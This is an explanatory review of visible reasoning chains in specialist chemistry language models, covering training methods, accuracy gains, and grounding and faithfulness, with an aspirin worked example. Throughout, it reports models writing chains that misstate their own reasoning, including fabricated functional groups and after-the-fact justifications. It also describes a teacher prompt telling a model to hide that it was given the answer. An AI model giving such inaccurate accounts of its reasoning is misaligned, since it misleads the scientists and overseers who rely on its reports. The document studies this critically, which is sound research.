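# Visible reasoning chains in specialist scientific language models: are they transparent, faithful and useful to scientists?

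## What is a visible reasoning chain, and what is it supposed to do for a scientist?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it to do this on a very large body of writing. To answer a question, the program picks a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Each new token depends on the text before it, including the program's own earlier output.

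A reasoning chain is text that a model writes before its final answer, set out as steps towards that answer. Researchers also call it a "chain of thought" or a "trace". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school-level question about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that one side is missing, uses Pythagoras's theorem to find that it is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Writing the steps down often improves the answer, because it breaks the problem into smaller ones and lets the model use each result in the next step. It also leaves a text that people can read. Users can ask for the steps, but developers now also train "reasoning models" that write them unprompted.

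A specialist model is a language model that developers have trained further on the data and tasks of one scientific field. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) justify this extra training in *ether0* by pointing out that the best general models of the time beat human experts on chemistry benchmarks, yet struggled to count the oxygen atoms in a molecule and proposed implausible ring structures. In *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of 28 disciplines, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) report that small models trained for one field often outperform far larger general ones in that field.

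Chemistry has several such models. ChemDFM-R, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Suzhou Laboratory, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its training concentrates on functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its characteristic behaviour. The research organisation FutureHouse built ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters that answers plain-language questions with molecules. Chem-R has 8 billion parameters and is the model that Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined most closely in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. RetroDFM-R works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that could make it. Outside chemistry, BioReason predicts biological pathways from DNA data, and AstroSage-70B answers questions about astronomy.

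Developers of these models often present the chain as a benefit separate from any gain in accuracy. In the abstract of *ChemDFM-R*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write, based on case studies, that explicit reasoning chains "significantly improve the model's reliability, transparency, and practicality" when people work with it. Many other researchers hold the same belief. Ferdinan and colleagues describe reasoning as turning a language model from an "opaque black box into explainable and interpretable inference engine". In a sample of 1,000 papers about reasoning chains, Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 treat the chain as showing how the model computes its answer and build a central claim on that. Among the 35 medical papers in the sample, the number was 14. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers.

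### What the user actually sees

Three different kinds of text go by the name of "the model's reasoning", and it matters which of them is on the screen.

One is the raw chain, the tokens the model produced on the way to its answer. Anyone who runs an open model, such as ether0, ChemDFM-R or Chem-R, can read it, but it can be hard to understand. ether0's chains drift between languages, and during training the model began to use invented words such as "reductamol". Narayanan and colleagues report that some chemists find this reasoning helpful or interesting while others find it "too alien to be useful", and that it grew stranger as training went on.

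The large commercial providers show a summary of the reasoning, if they show anything. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens of its hosted models and supplies a summary on request, but its open models return the raw chain with the response, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" that a developer can switch on. A scientist who reads a summary is therefore one step further from the computation, and the summary may omit a mistake that was in the raw chain.

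The remaining kind is an explanation that a model writes after the answer exists, as happens whenever a user reads an answer and then asks why. A different model from the one that answered can write it. For a user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers and raw chains from DeepSeek R1, had GPT-4o-mini summarise the chains, and had DeepSeek V3 write explanations defending the answers. The chain, the summary and the explanation can all look like an account of the same thinking.

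An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but a chain written before the answer may not have caused it either. If the model was already going to give that answer when it began to write, and the steps did not affect it, the chain is an after-the-fact justification.

### Aspirin, and a chain with a mistake in it

Chemists can write the structure of a molecule as a line of characters in a notation from the 1980s, SMILES, which suits language models because it is already text. Aspirin looks like this:

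`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

Each letter is an atom, C for carbon and O for oxygen. Hydrogen atoms are implicit. "=" marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring such as benzene, and the two matching digits mark the atoms that bond to close the ring. One molecule can have several correct strings. For example, NCATS, a US government research centre, writes the ring in aspirin as alternating single and double bonds. The molecular formula, C9H8O4, is the same for every correct string.

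In an invented example, a chemist gives a model this string and asks whether the molecule is an acid. The model writes a reasoning chain stating that the molecule contains an ester, a carboxylic acid, a benzene ring and an amide, that carboxylic acids give up a proton in water, and that the answer is therefore yes. The answer is right, but the list of functional groups is wrong.

| Group in the chain | Where it is in the string | Present in aspirin? |
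|---|---|---|
| Ester | the first `C(=O)O`, which joins onto the ring | yes |
| Benzene ring | `c1ccccc1` | yes |
| Carboxylic acid | `C(=O)O` at the end | yes |
| Amide | nowhere; an amide needs a nitrogen atom, and there is no N | no |

The *acetylsalicylic acid* entry in ChEBI, a public database of small molecules, classifies aspirin under benzoic acids and phenyl acetates. These classes account for the acid, the ring and the ester, but not the amide.

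The chain is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. Amides are common in medicines, and paracetamol, another common painkiller, has one. A tired reader could easily accept the word "amide", while a chemist who checks for a nitrogen atom will not.

A statement in the chain is grounded if it is true of the molecule in question (or of the patient, or the data). Three of the four groups here are grounded, which anyone with the structure can check without knowing about the model. The chemistry study would count the amide as a fabricated claim because the chain mentions this functional group but it is absent from the question, the answer and any reference molecule. Real chains contain the same kind of error. In one example from Li and colleagues, Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule after a chain that mentioned nitrogen atoms, although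 the molecule has none.

A reasoning chain is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model to give its answer, which nobody can tell just by reading the chain. Barez and colleagues require that a faithful explanation "identifies all causally important factors" and gets the relations between them right. The contrast between plausible and faithful explanations is also used outside chemistry. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, credits Jacovi and Goldberg with setting it out formally.

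A chain can be grounded and still unfaithful. Strike the amide from the example, and everything left is true. But aspirin turns up constantly in chemical writing, often under its formal name, acetylsalicylic acid. The model may have linked the familiar string to that name and answered yes because of the name's last word, with the talk of protons along for show. The difference matters as soon as the chemist adds a single character:

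`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)OC`

This is the methyl ester of aspirin. The extra carbon turns the carboxylic acid into a second ester, so the correct answer is now no. If the model used the acid group, as its chain implies, it should change its answer. If it instead relied on the molecule's resemblance to aspirin, it may well still answer yes, and a reader could not have predicted this from the original chain, even though every statement in it was true.

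A false statement in a chain can also influence the answer, because it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. If the same model were asked how many nitrogen atoms the molecule has, the amide in the chain might lead it to answer "one". The chain would then be ungrounded but would correctly show why the answer was wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced the SMILES fragments that Chem-R drafts in its chains with valid but wrong structures, some right answers became wrong. Swapping the names of functional groups, however, had a smaller effect. So the invented amide might not affect the answer, and a reader of the chain cannot tell whether it does.

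Papers disagree somewhat about how much a chain can leave out and still be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain compresses the reasoning and cannot fairly be expected to mention every influence, so a chain with a gap may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In the aspirin case, if the model had used both the acid group and the familiar name, a chain that mentioned only the group would be incomplete but perhaps still useful. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they do not require a chain to spell out every internal computation, only the critical causes. That standard seems right to me here, because if the name alone decided the answer, leaving it out would mislead the chemist about the methyl ester.

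### Three uses, and what each one needs

Zhao and colleagues expect the chain to let people verify answers, find and correct errors, and pick up new ideas. A chain that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Someone may read the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues read it this way when they write that reasoning before answering "directly demonstrates how and why the LLM arrives at the answer". Such an account would let a chemist guess in advance where the model will fail, as with the methyl ester, and show a developer what to repair. But it has to be faithful, and a chain can be unfaithful even if everything it says about the molecule is true.

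Someone else may read the chain as an argument and check it. How the text was produced doesn't matter for this purpose, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. The statements have to be grounded, the conclusion has to follow from them, and the reader has to be able to check both. A true statement can still be irrelevant to the conclusion, as when a chain notes that aspirin contains an ester, which has no bearing on its melting point. In chemistry, part of the checking is easy because software can match the name of a functional group against the structure of the molecule. In medicine, clinicians do most of the checking, and they can find many errors. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a diagnostic model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

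A chain can also be a source of ideas. In one of their dialogues, about catalysts, Zhao and colleagues draw most of their inspiration from the chain and little from the answers. An idea has to be relevant, new to the person who reads it, and cheap enough to test. It does not have to be faithful to anything, and it can even start from a false premise, because scientists can then test it by experiment. A bad chain used this way wastes laboratory time, but scientists can see that waste.

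Authors tend to treat these uses as one. Zhao and colleagues write that the chain allows people to confirm that an answer is correct or to identify why the model made a mistake. A reader can confirm an answer if the chain gives an argument that can be checked, but finding the cause of a mistake requires a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Evidence that a chain has one of these properties is not evidence that it has the other. In their abstract, "transparency" is a claim about faithfulness, while "reliability" might mean that the answers are right more often or that a reader can more easily spot the wrong ones. "Practicality" depends on what scientists manage to do with the model, which nobody can establish by inspecting the text.

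### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to the model, while reliance is acting on its answer. A questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance, because the two often occur together but not always. A chemist may think highly of a model and still check every structure by hand, and a student with a deadline may copy out an answer they doubt.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so more reliance is not in itself an improvement. Palod and colleagues measure much the same thing, which they call "appropriate trust", by asking people to judge whether each answer is correct. The measure has to count both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, because someone could get a perfect score on one of these by accepting or rejecting every answer, without learning anything from the chain.

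The aspirin example shows how a reasoning chain can mislead a scientist who uses it to judge an answer. A careful chemist might notice the false claim about an amide, conclude that the model does not understand the molecule, and reject a correct answer. On a different question, the same chemist might find nothing false in the chain and accept a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found both combinations in Chem-R's output, with correct answers after fabricated claims and wrong answers after chains in which their software detected none.

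## How are specialist models trained to write reasoning chains, and does the reasoning improve their answers?

Developers can teach a language model to write reasoning chains by training it to imitate examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own chains and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers used both methods for ChemDFM-R, ether0 and Chem-R, but did not reward any of these models for making true statements in its chain.

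### How ChemDFM-R learned to write chains

Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose open model, and trained it further in four stages. The first stage, pretraining, used 24,728 of the 30,840 total GPU-hours. It continued the model's training in next-token prediction on ChemFG, a chemistry corpus of 101 billion tokens. About 79 billion of those tokens come from papers and textbooks, and the rest describe 30 million molecules and 7 million reactions.

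The annotations are in the part about molecules and reactions. Zhao and colleagues extended a software library to recognise 241 types of functional group, and used it to list the groups in every molecule. For a reaction, the software finds the atoms whose bonds change and records which groups they belong to before and after. Three graduate-level chemists checked samples of 100 and found the annotations correct for 98% of the molecules and 89% of the reactions.

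The next stage was instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. The 2.5 million chemical examples covered tasks such as translating SMILES strings into systematic names, predicting reaction yields and answering school exam questions. Zhao and colleagues mixed in twice as many general examples to preserve the model's other abilities. The resulting model, ChemDFM-I, is a useful baseline because its chemical examples had answers but no reasoning.

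Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning chains during distillation, which means training one model on the output of others. They thought general models were too weak in chemistry to be the only teachers, so they combined three sources. About 70% of the chemical examples came from the instruction-tuning data, again without reasoning, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. About 22% were "pseudo-reasoning", which replaces the chain with a description of the functional groups in the question. Only about 8% had full reasoning chains, which came from the general reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

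Reinforcement learning was the shortest stage, taking 268 GPU-hours and using 121,811 samples. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks whose answers software can check. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and each response earned reward for following the required format and for a correct answer. The software first converted any SMILES string to a standard form, so a correct molecule written in an unusual way still counted. Apart from its format, the reasoning chain did not affect the reward.

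### Example chains from teachers who knew the answer

Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher models the question, the correct answer and a list of the functional groups involved, so the models only had to write a rationale, not solve the problem. In one of their examples, o3-mini completely misunderstood the reaction when given only the question. With the correct answer added, it still mistook a chloro-ketone for an acyl chloride and based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. It wrote a rationale without errors only when it also had the list of functional groups.

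Three chemists then rated 264 of the rationales. They judged 177 (67%) to be good and 60 (23%) to have minor flaws, such as skipped steps. The other 27 (10%) had substantive problems, such as logical errors or nonsense. Zhao and colleagues kept flawed rationales in the training data because they are hard to pick out systematically and the team expected reinforcement learning to correct the errors.

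These example chains are after-the-fact justifications, since the teacher had the answer before writing them. ChemDFM-R's own chains are not necessarily so, because when a chemist asks the trained model a question, nobody supplies the answer, and the model writes its chain first. People can also learn a method that works on new problems by studying worked solutions written by someone who already knew the answers. The reinforcement learning stage also uses chains that the model wrote without the answer.

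But the student may also learn to write unjustified steps, because its teacher had the answer when writing the chains. The teacher could pick the right one of several plausible products without giving a reason. The student learns to write such steps with the same confidence, but must get the product from somewhere other than its chain, perhaps from the direct knowledge that ChemDFM-I already had. Similarly, the teacher could copy the list of functional groups from software, while the trained model has only the SMILES string. The model learns to open a chain with a confident list of groups, but not necessarily to identify them from the string. This is an inference from how Zhao and colleagues made the examples, but it would help explain why the model still invents groups after training on so many correct lists.

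### What ether0 and Chem-R did differently

The teacher model in *Chem-R* also saw the correct answers when it wrote reasoning chains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, on questions and answers without reasoning. A larger Llama model, the teacher, then attempted each type of task several times and used its successes and failures to write a step-by-step template with warnings about common mistakes. It was then given the functional groups and the correct answer, and wrote chains that followed the template. The prompt told it to write "as if you are deducing the answer from scratch" and never to mention that it had the answer.

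For some tasks the teacher had even more help. When the question was whether a molecule inhibits HIV, the prompt included the result of a laboratory activity test and a note that this result could override the structural analysis. A model that is later given only the structure can imitate such a chain only by making up a test result.

Wang and colleagues filtered the chains by cutting the answer off each one, having a model write the answer again from the reasoning alone, and keeping the chain only if the new answer was correct. A chain that passes leads to the right answer but can still contain a false step. The filter is also easy to pass on yes-or-no questions, because their template ends the chain with a verdict that the model only has to copy.

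When Wang and colleagues withheld the correct information from the teacher model, the student's score on predicting reaction products fell from 0.69 to 0.13. After distillation, they applied reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy alone, and drew more questions from the tasks on which the model was weakest.

ether0 took another route. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, skipped the chemical pretraining and relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with 640,730 problems in 375 categories. They tried to use only molecules that chemists have actually made, and many answers come straight from measurements, such as whether a compound crosses the barrier between blood and brain. Some of the checking relies on prediction, however. One machine-learning model estimates whether an edited molecule is more soluble, and another predicts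 whether a proposed reaction would give the target.

Narayanan and colleagues took their example chains from DeepSeek-R1, which attempted the problems without being given the answers. It succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of them. They kept the chains with wrong answers because they wanted only a starting point from which ether0 could learn by trial and error. They used another language model to reject chains that presumed the answer, but this removed only a few. After shortening, 14,021 chains remained. ether0 was therefore first trained on real attempts to solve the problems, most of them wrong, whereas ChemDFM-R and Chem-R were trained on chains from models that were right because they had been given the answers.

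Narayanan and colleagues then trained seven specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one task or a group of related tasks. They trained a single model on correct responses from those runs, then finished with reinforcement learning on all tasks. A response generally received a reward of 1 if its format and answer were both correct, and 0 otherwise. The specialists could also receive some partial credit, and late in training there was a bonus for molecules without undesirable chemical groups.

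As the specialist models became more accurate, their reasoning chains became stranger. A language model that graded the chains rated almost all of them "great" at the start of training but marked down more and more as training went on, especially for naming molecules, editing their solubility and planning syntheses. Narayanan and colleagues removed the worst chains before training the combined model, which raised its accuracy by a few percentage points. But they instructed the grader not to assess the accuracy of scientific claims, so a fluent, relevant chain would have passed even if it discussed an amide that the molecule didn't contain.

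### What reasoning adds to accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested ChemDFM-R before and after its last two training stages. They used two collections of chemistry tasks, SciKnowEval and ChemEval, and averaged five runs.

| Tasks | ChemDFM-I (before) | ChemDFM-R (after) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, text | 78.8 | 76.7 | −2.1 |
| SciKnowEval, molecules | 50.6 | 51.1 | +0.5 |
| SciKnowEval, reactions | 91.1 | 93.8 | +2.7 |
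| **SciKnowEval, all** | **69.7** | **69.1** | **−0.6** |
| ChemEval, text | 81.2 | 78.3 | −2.9 |
| ChemEval, molecules | 68.4 | 83.5 | +15.1 |
| ChemEval, reactions | 54.6 | 58.5 | +3.9 |
| **ChemEval, all** | **70.7** | **73.8** | **+3.1** |

The reasoning stages raised the ChemEval score by three points and left the SciKnowEval score about the same. The gain on ChemEval's molecule tasks is large and well beyond the variation between runs, but the gain on its reaction tasks is not. The SciKnowEval score did not rise partly because the model got worse at text tasks, which make up ten of the benchmark's nineteen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it got worse because reinforcement learning included no purely textual tasks. They also found that the reasoning stages weakened numerical prediction. Almost all the molecule and reaction tasks on which ChemDFM-R does worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B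 model require a numerical answer, such as the yield of a reaction.

It is tempting to credit the 15 points to reasoning, but the stages also gave the model more practice at answering directly. Zhao and colleagues varied the sources of the distillation data and applied reinforcement learning each time:

| Chemical examples used in distillation | SciKnowEval | ChemEval | ChemEval, molecules only |
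|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.2 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| teachers' chains only | 67.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| teachers' chains and instruction data | 69.1 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| teachers' chains, instruction data and pseudo-reasoning | 69.5 | 75.8 | 84.5 |

Training on the teachers' chains alone made the model slightly worse than no distillation. The large improvement on molecules came with the instruction data, which contains no reasoning. Those examples may have preserved knowledge that the model then used in its chains, as Zhao and colleagues intended, or the extra practice at direct answers may have caused most of the improvement. Giving ChemDFM-I the same extra practice without any chains would help separate these explanations. The further gain from pseudo-reasoning is too small to rely on, because the full recipe scores 75.8 on ChemEval here but 73.8 in the main results, a bigger difference than the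 one between the last two rows.

Chem-R's results fit less well with the idea that reasoning makes a specialist model accurate. After the first phase of training, which used only questions and answers, the model already scored within 0.03 of the finished version on seven of nine tasks. It scored slightly higher on some, with 0.40 against 0.39 for planning syntheses and 0.52 against 0.49 for naming molecules. Training on reasoning chains then lowered most of these scores, and reinforcement learning raised them again.

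The finished model was clearly better on two tasks. Its score for choosing reagents rose from 0.55 to 0.69, and its score for predicting whether a reaction gives a high yield rose from 0.11 to 0.85. But yield prediction was a yes-or-no question, and a score of 0.11 on such a question reflects some problem other than a lack of reasoning. Reinforcement learning without the teacher's chains had already raised that score to 0.80. Wang and colleagues conclude that all three phases are essential, but they also say that the first cannot provide the reasoning "necessary for explainability". Most of Chem-R's tasks showed no clear gain in score, so any benefit from the reasoning on those tasks would have to be explainability.

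ether0 offers the best-controlled comparison of the three. Narayanan and colleagues trained a second model on the same distillation data with the reasoning removed and the other settings unchanged. The model that reasoned did better on most tasks, though the benefit varied:

- When ether0 had to propose a molecule with a given formula or given functional groups, reasoning helped a lot. During training its chains grew longer, with more checking, backtracking, setting of subgoals and working backwards from the goal.
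- When it had to turn a systematic name into a structure or predict the product of a reaction, the chains grew longer without much change in these behaviours, and the gains were more modest.
- When it had to edit a molecule's solubility or complete a SMILES string, neither the length nor the behaviours changed much, and reasoning brought no clear benefit.

This pattern makes sense because a model that can count oxygen atoms can easily check and repair a molecule with the wrong number of them in writing, but it cannot check solubility that way. A language model counted the behaviours from the text, so the counts describe the text of the chains, not the computation behind it.

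Reasoning also has uneven effects in general models. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with its optional thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised its SciKnowEval score from 61.4 to 69.9, partly because its score on chemical calculations rose from 53.9 to 91.4. Its ChemEval score rose only from 53.1 to 55.7. On yes-or-no questions from the FGBench benchmark about how changing a functional group affects a molecule's properties, thinking lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 59.4%.

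The measured gain from reasoning depends on what counts as answering without it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They then forced direct answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. With reasoning, the most accurate of their 36 models scored 2.7 points higher than when it was merely asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to give one. Qwen3's small gain on ChemEval could therefore be an underestimate. ether0's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because its control model was trained on examples without reasoning.

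Even a real gain in accuracy may not come from true statements in the reasoning chain. Li and colleagues point out that a chain may help simply by giving the model space to draft part of a structure.

### Why rewarding right answers does not reward true chains

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final answer. Li and colleagues give a short argument that such a reward cannot tell a true chain from a false one if both lead to the same answer. For a question $x$, suppose the model writes the chain $T$ with probability $\pi(T \mid x)$ and then the answer $A$ with probability $\pi(A \mid x, T)$. If $r(A)$ is the reward for the answer, the average reward is

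$$J = \sum_T \sum_A \pi(T \mid x)\,\pi(A \mid x, T)\,r(A) = \sum_A \pi(A \mid x)\,r(A).$$

The two expressions are equal because $r(A)$ does not depend on $T$, so one can first sum the probabilities over all chains. This sum, $\pi(A \mid x)$, is the probability that the model gives the answer $A$, whichever chain it writes. Two models with the same answer probabilities therefore receive the same average reward, even if their chains differ.

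Take two made-up models and the question of whether a molecule is an acid. Half the time the molecule is aspirin, and half the time it is aspirin's methyl ester, which has no acid group. Both models are right about aspirin 90% of the time and about the ester 70% of the time. Model 1 mentions only groups that are there. Model 2 adds an amide to every chain. Their average rewards are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) = 0.8$$

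in both cases. One has no false chains and the other has nothing else, but the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

The same thing happens inside a single training step. ether0 and Chem-R use a method called GRPO, and ChemDFM-R uses a variant of it. The model writes several responses to one question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a third model invents an amide in half its chains, with no effect on its answers, and writes four responses about aspirin:

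| Chain | Answer | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | right | 1 | +1 |
| invents an amide | right | 1 | +1 |
| true | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| invents an amide | wrong | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. It reinforces the chain with the invented amide exactly as much as the true chain.

This assumes the amide has no effect on the answer. If chains with the amide ended in the right answer only 60% of the time and true chains 90% of the time, true chains would receive more reward on average and become more common. An outcome reward can therefore favour true chains, but only to the extent that their truth improves the answers.

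*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is optimistic about training that rewards only correct answers. It counts a response as a success only if both the chain and the answer are correct, and by that measure the training improved the models from early on, including on questions they had not seen. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious and argues that such training does not ensure that the reasoning is verifiable or that it affects the answer.

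The two positions are compatible because much depends on the task. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a puzzle in which the model sees arrows linking points into two separate chains and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The type of model in the proof cannot produce the answer in one step, but it can follow the arrows one by one. A reward for correct final answers can therefore teach it to write out the steps, provided the training data are suitable.

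On most of Chem-R's tasks, however, the model could do about as well before it had seen any reasoning chains, so its answers did not depend on the steps being true or even present. Li and colleagues measured how many of the functional groups named in the chains were fabricated at different stages of training. The figure was 34.7% in the original Llama model, 22.1% after training on chemistry and example chains, and 22.6% after reinforcement learning on answers alone. It fell to 4.3% only when they retrained the model with a process reward, which also depends on the content of the chain.

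Imitating better examples thus removed some of the false claims, but rewarding right answers removed none. This matters for ChemDFM-R, which was trained on the flawed tenth of its teachers' rationales in the hope that reinforcement learning would correct them. The reward could correct a flaw only if the flaw led to wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the finished model's chains contain incorrect chemistry and that some do not match the answer that follows.

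## What do the published case studies show?

Zhao and colleagues use three conversations and a set of expert ratings to support their claim about ChemDFM-R working with people. They took the topics for both from chemistry papers published in 2025, too late to be in the model's training data.

### Three conversations with ChemDFM-R

Two of the conversations are about the oxygen evolution reaction, the half of water splitting that produces oxygen gas. In acid, two water molecules lose four protons and four electrons and become one oxygen molecule:

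$$2\,\mathrm{H_2O} \rightarrow \mathrm{O_2} + 4\,\mathrm{H^+} + 4\,e^-$$

In the conversation about catalysts, Zhao and colleagues play a researcher looking for a project. They ask ChemDFM-R to introduce the reaction and find the answer "relatively rigid". But the chain mentions that the reaction needs a transition metal oxide as a catalyst, so they ask which oxides to use. The answer lists several, and the chain describes iridium oxide as "particularly notable". Iridium is very expensive, so they ask how to make the catalyst cheaper without making it worse. The answer is to combine metal oxides and improve the catalyst's shape and surface area, which is close to the approach in one of the 2025 papers. Zhao and colleagues credit the chains with nearly all of the inspiration.

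These hints were useful but modest. Iridium oxide is a standard catalyst for this reaction in acid, so a chemist new to the field would soon come across it. The researcher, not the model, brought up the price of iridium, which turned the hint into a research question. Zhao and colleagues had also picked the paper beforehand, so they knew which hints were worth following. The paper is too recent for the model to have memorised it, but chemists were mixing oxides and increasing surface areas long before 2025.

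The conversation about the mechanism starts with the same question, but this time the user is a newcomer who cannot tell whether the answer is right. The chain includes the formation of an oxygen-oxygen bond as a key step, but the answer omits it. The newcomer notices the inconsistency, asks about it and gets a better answer. The omission was serious because each water molecule has one oxygen atom and the product has two joined, so a complete mechanism must include a step that joins them.

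In this case the chain helped because its mismatch with the answer warned that something was wrong. It would have helped less if both texts had left out the bond. But a mismatch doesn't show which text is wrong. Here it was the answer, but if a chain invents an amide and the answer rightly ignores it, a newcomer who asks about the inconsistency might talk the model out of a correct answer.

The remaining conversation is about an epoxide, a ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. Chemists can make one by adding oxygen to a carbon-carbon double bond. The oxygen can attach from either side of the bond, giving two products with different three-dimensional shapes, which form here in a ratio of 5 to 1. When the user asks why, the model gives a rather general answer, but its reasoning chain includes more detail about the geometry of the double bond and the arrangement of the groups around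 it. The user asks about these details and again gets a better answer. However, factors like these matter in most reactions of this kind, so naming them is not enough to explain why the ratio is 5 to 1 rather than 2 to 1.

### What follows from the conversations

The conversations show that a chain can contain correct and useful material that is missing from the answer, and that a reader can use it to ask a better question. Zhao and colleagues chose the cases and played the researcher themselves, so we cannot tell from the conversations how often this happens.

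The case studies also did not include the same tasks with the chain hidden. In all three conversations the chain helped by supplying text that the answer lacked, so a longer answer might have helped just as much. A user who saw only the answer could have asked whether the mechanism was missing anything, or asked for more detail about the epoxide. Comparing these follow-ups with those of users who saw the chain would show whether the chain made a difference.

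None of the conversations includes a chain that misleads the user. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ChemDFM-R's chains are occasionally wrong or inconsistent with the answer, but they don't report how often either happens. They hope to fix the inconsistency by rewarding the model when its chain and answer agree, but this would also remove the warning that helped the newcomer. The change would be an improvement if the model then included the missing bond in its answer, but not if it left the bond out of the chain as well.

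Ferdinan and colleagues argue that "an imperfect explanation is better than no explanation at all", because people can at least audit it. They add that experts are more willing to use models whose steps they can check. The conversation about the mechanism is a good example of such an audit. Whether the argument holds in general depends on how often readers catch errors and how often a convincing chain leads them to accept one, which takes a controlled experiment to measure.

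### How chemists rated the chains

For the expert assessment, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten graduate-level questions, two from each of five branches of chemistry. Two of the ten cover the same reactions as the conversations. Most require an explanation, such as why a compound emits light or why a polymer conducts ions so well. Five graduate-level chemists rated, on five 5-point scales, conversations in which different models answered these questions.

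| Model | Chemical correctness | Answer accuracy | Analytical coverage | Reasoning coherence | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-R | 4.52 | 4.28 | 3.94 | 4.62 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.10 | 3.88 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 3.62 |
| o4-mini (answer only) | 3.94 | 3.96 | 3.84 | 4.16 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-14B (thinking) | 3.56 | 3.92 | 4.24 | 3.98 | 3.00 |
| ether0 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 1.56 |

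ChemDFM-R did best on every scale except coverage. Zhao and colleagues explain that it usually considers one or a few possibilities, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B often write more than 1,000 tokens and list many. A short chain is quicker to check, but if it omits competing explanations, the reader gets no reminder to consider them.

ChemDFM-R's lead of 0.42 over DeepSeek-R1 in chemical correctness is less secure than it looks. If all five chemists scored every model on all ten questions, each average comes from 50 scores, and the lead amounts to 21 points in total. A single question on which all five gave ChemDFM-R a 5 and DeepSeek-R1 a 1 would account for 20 of those points. ether0's very low scores are also weak evidence about its ability in chemistry, because its developers trained it to answer with molecules and only one of the ten questions asks for one.

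OpenAI does not reveal o4-mini's reasoning chain, so the chemists rated the model on its answers alone. They gave it 4.12 for information density, which Zhao and colleagues define as the density of useful information in the chain. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B scored lower, although the chemists could read their chains. o4-mini also came second for answer accuracy. Because the chemists rated o4-mini well for reasoning they could not see, it is hard to treat the ratings as a measure of what the chain adds.

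The ratings also do not measure decisions, because the chemists did not have to accept or reject any answers. They could see the chains while judging the answers, so a persuasive chain could have raised the accuracy score.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar assessment of Chem-R. Chemists with PhDs rated 50 responses from Chem-R, ether0, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six scales, including chemical soundness, logical coherence and expert-level insight. Chem-R came first on all six, and Wang and colleagues infer that it could be a more trustworthy tool. Yet Li and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the functional groups named in Chem-R's chains were fabricated. Chem-R could make these errors and still rank first if the other models did worse, so a top rating for chemical soundness does not mean that its statements are true.

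Some developers make claims about trust without asking any users. *From What to Why* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) promises "human-trustable rationales" from ChemMAS, a system of cooperating models that recommends conditions for chemical reactions. A language model scored how well the rationales supported questions and answers derived from experts. ChemMAS scored 92.8, while general models scored between 62.5 and 77.2. Yang and colleagues also compared some of the system's intermediate findings with human annotations, and 95.8% of the main functional groups were correct. This comparison is useful evidence that those findings are grounded, but it doesn't show that people trust the rationales or should trust them.

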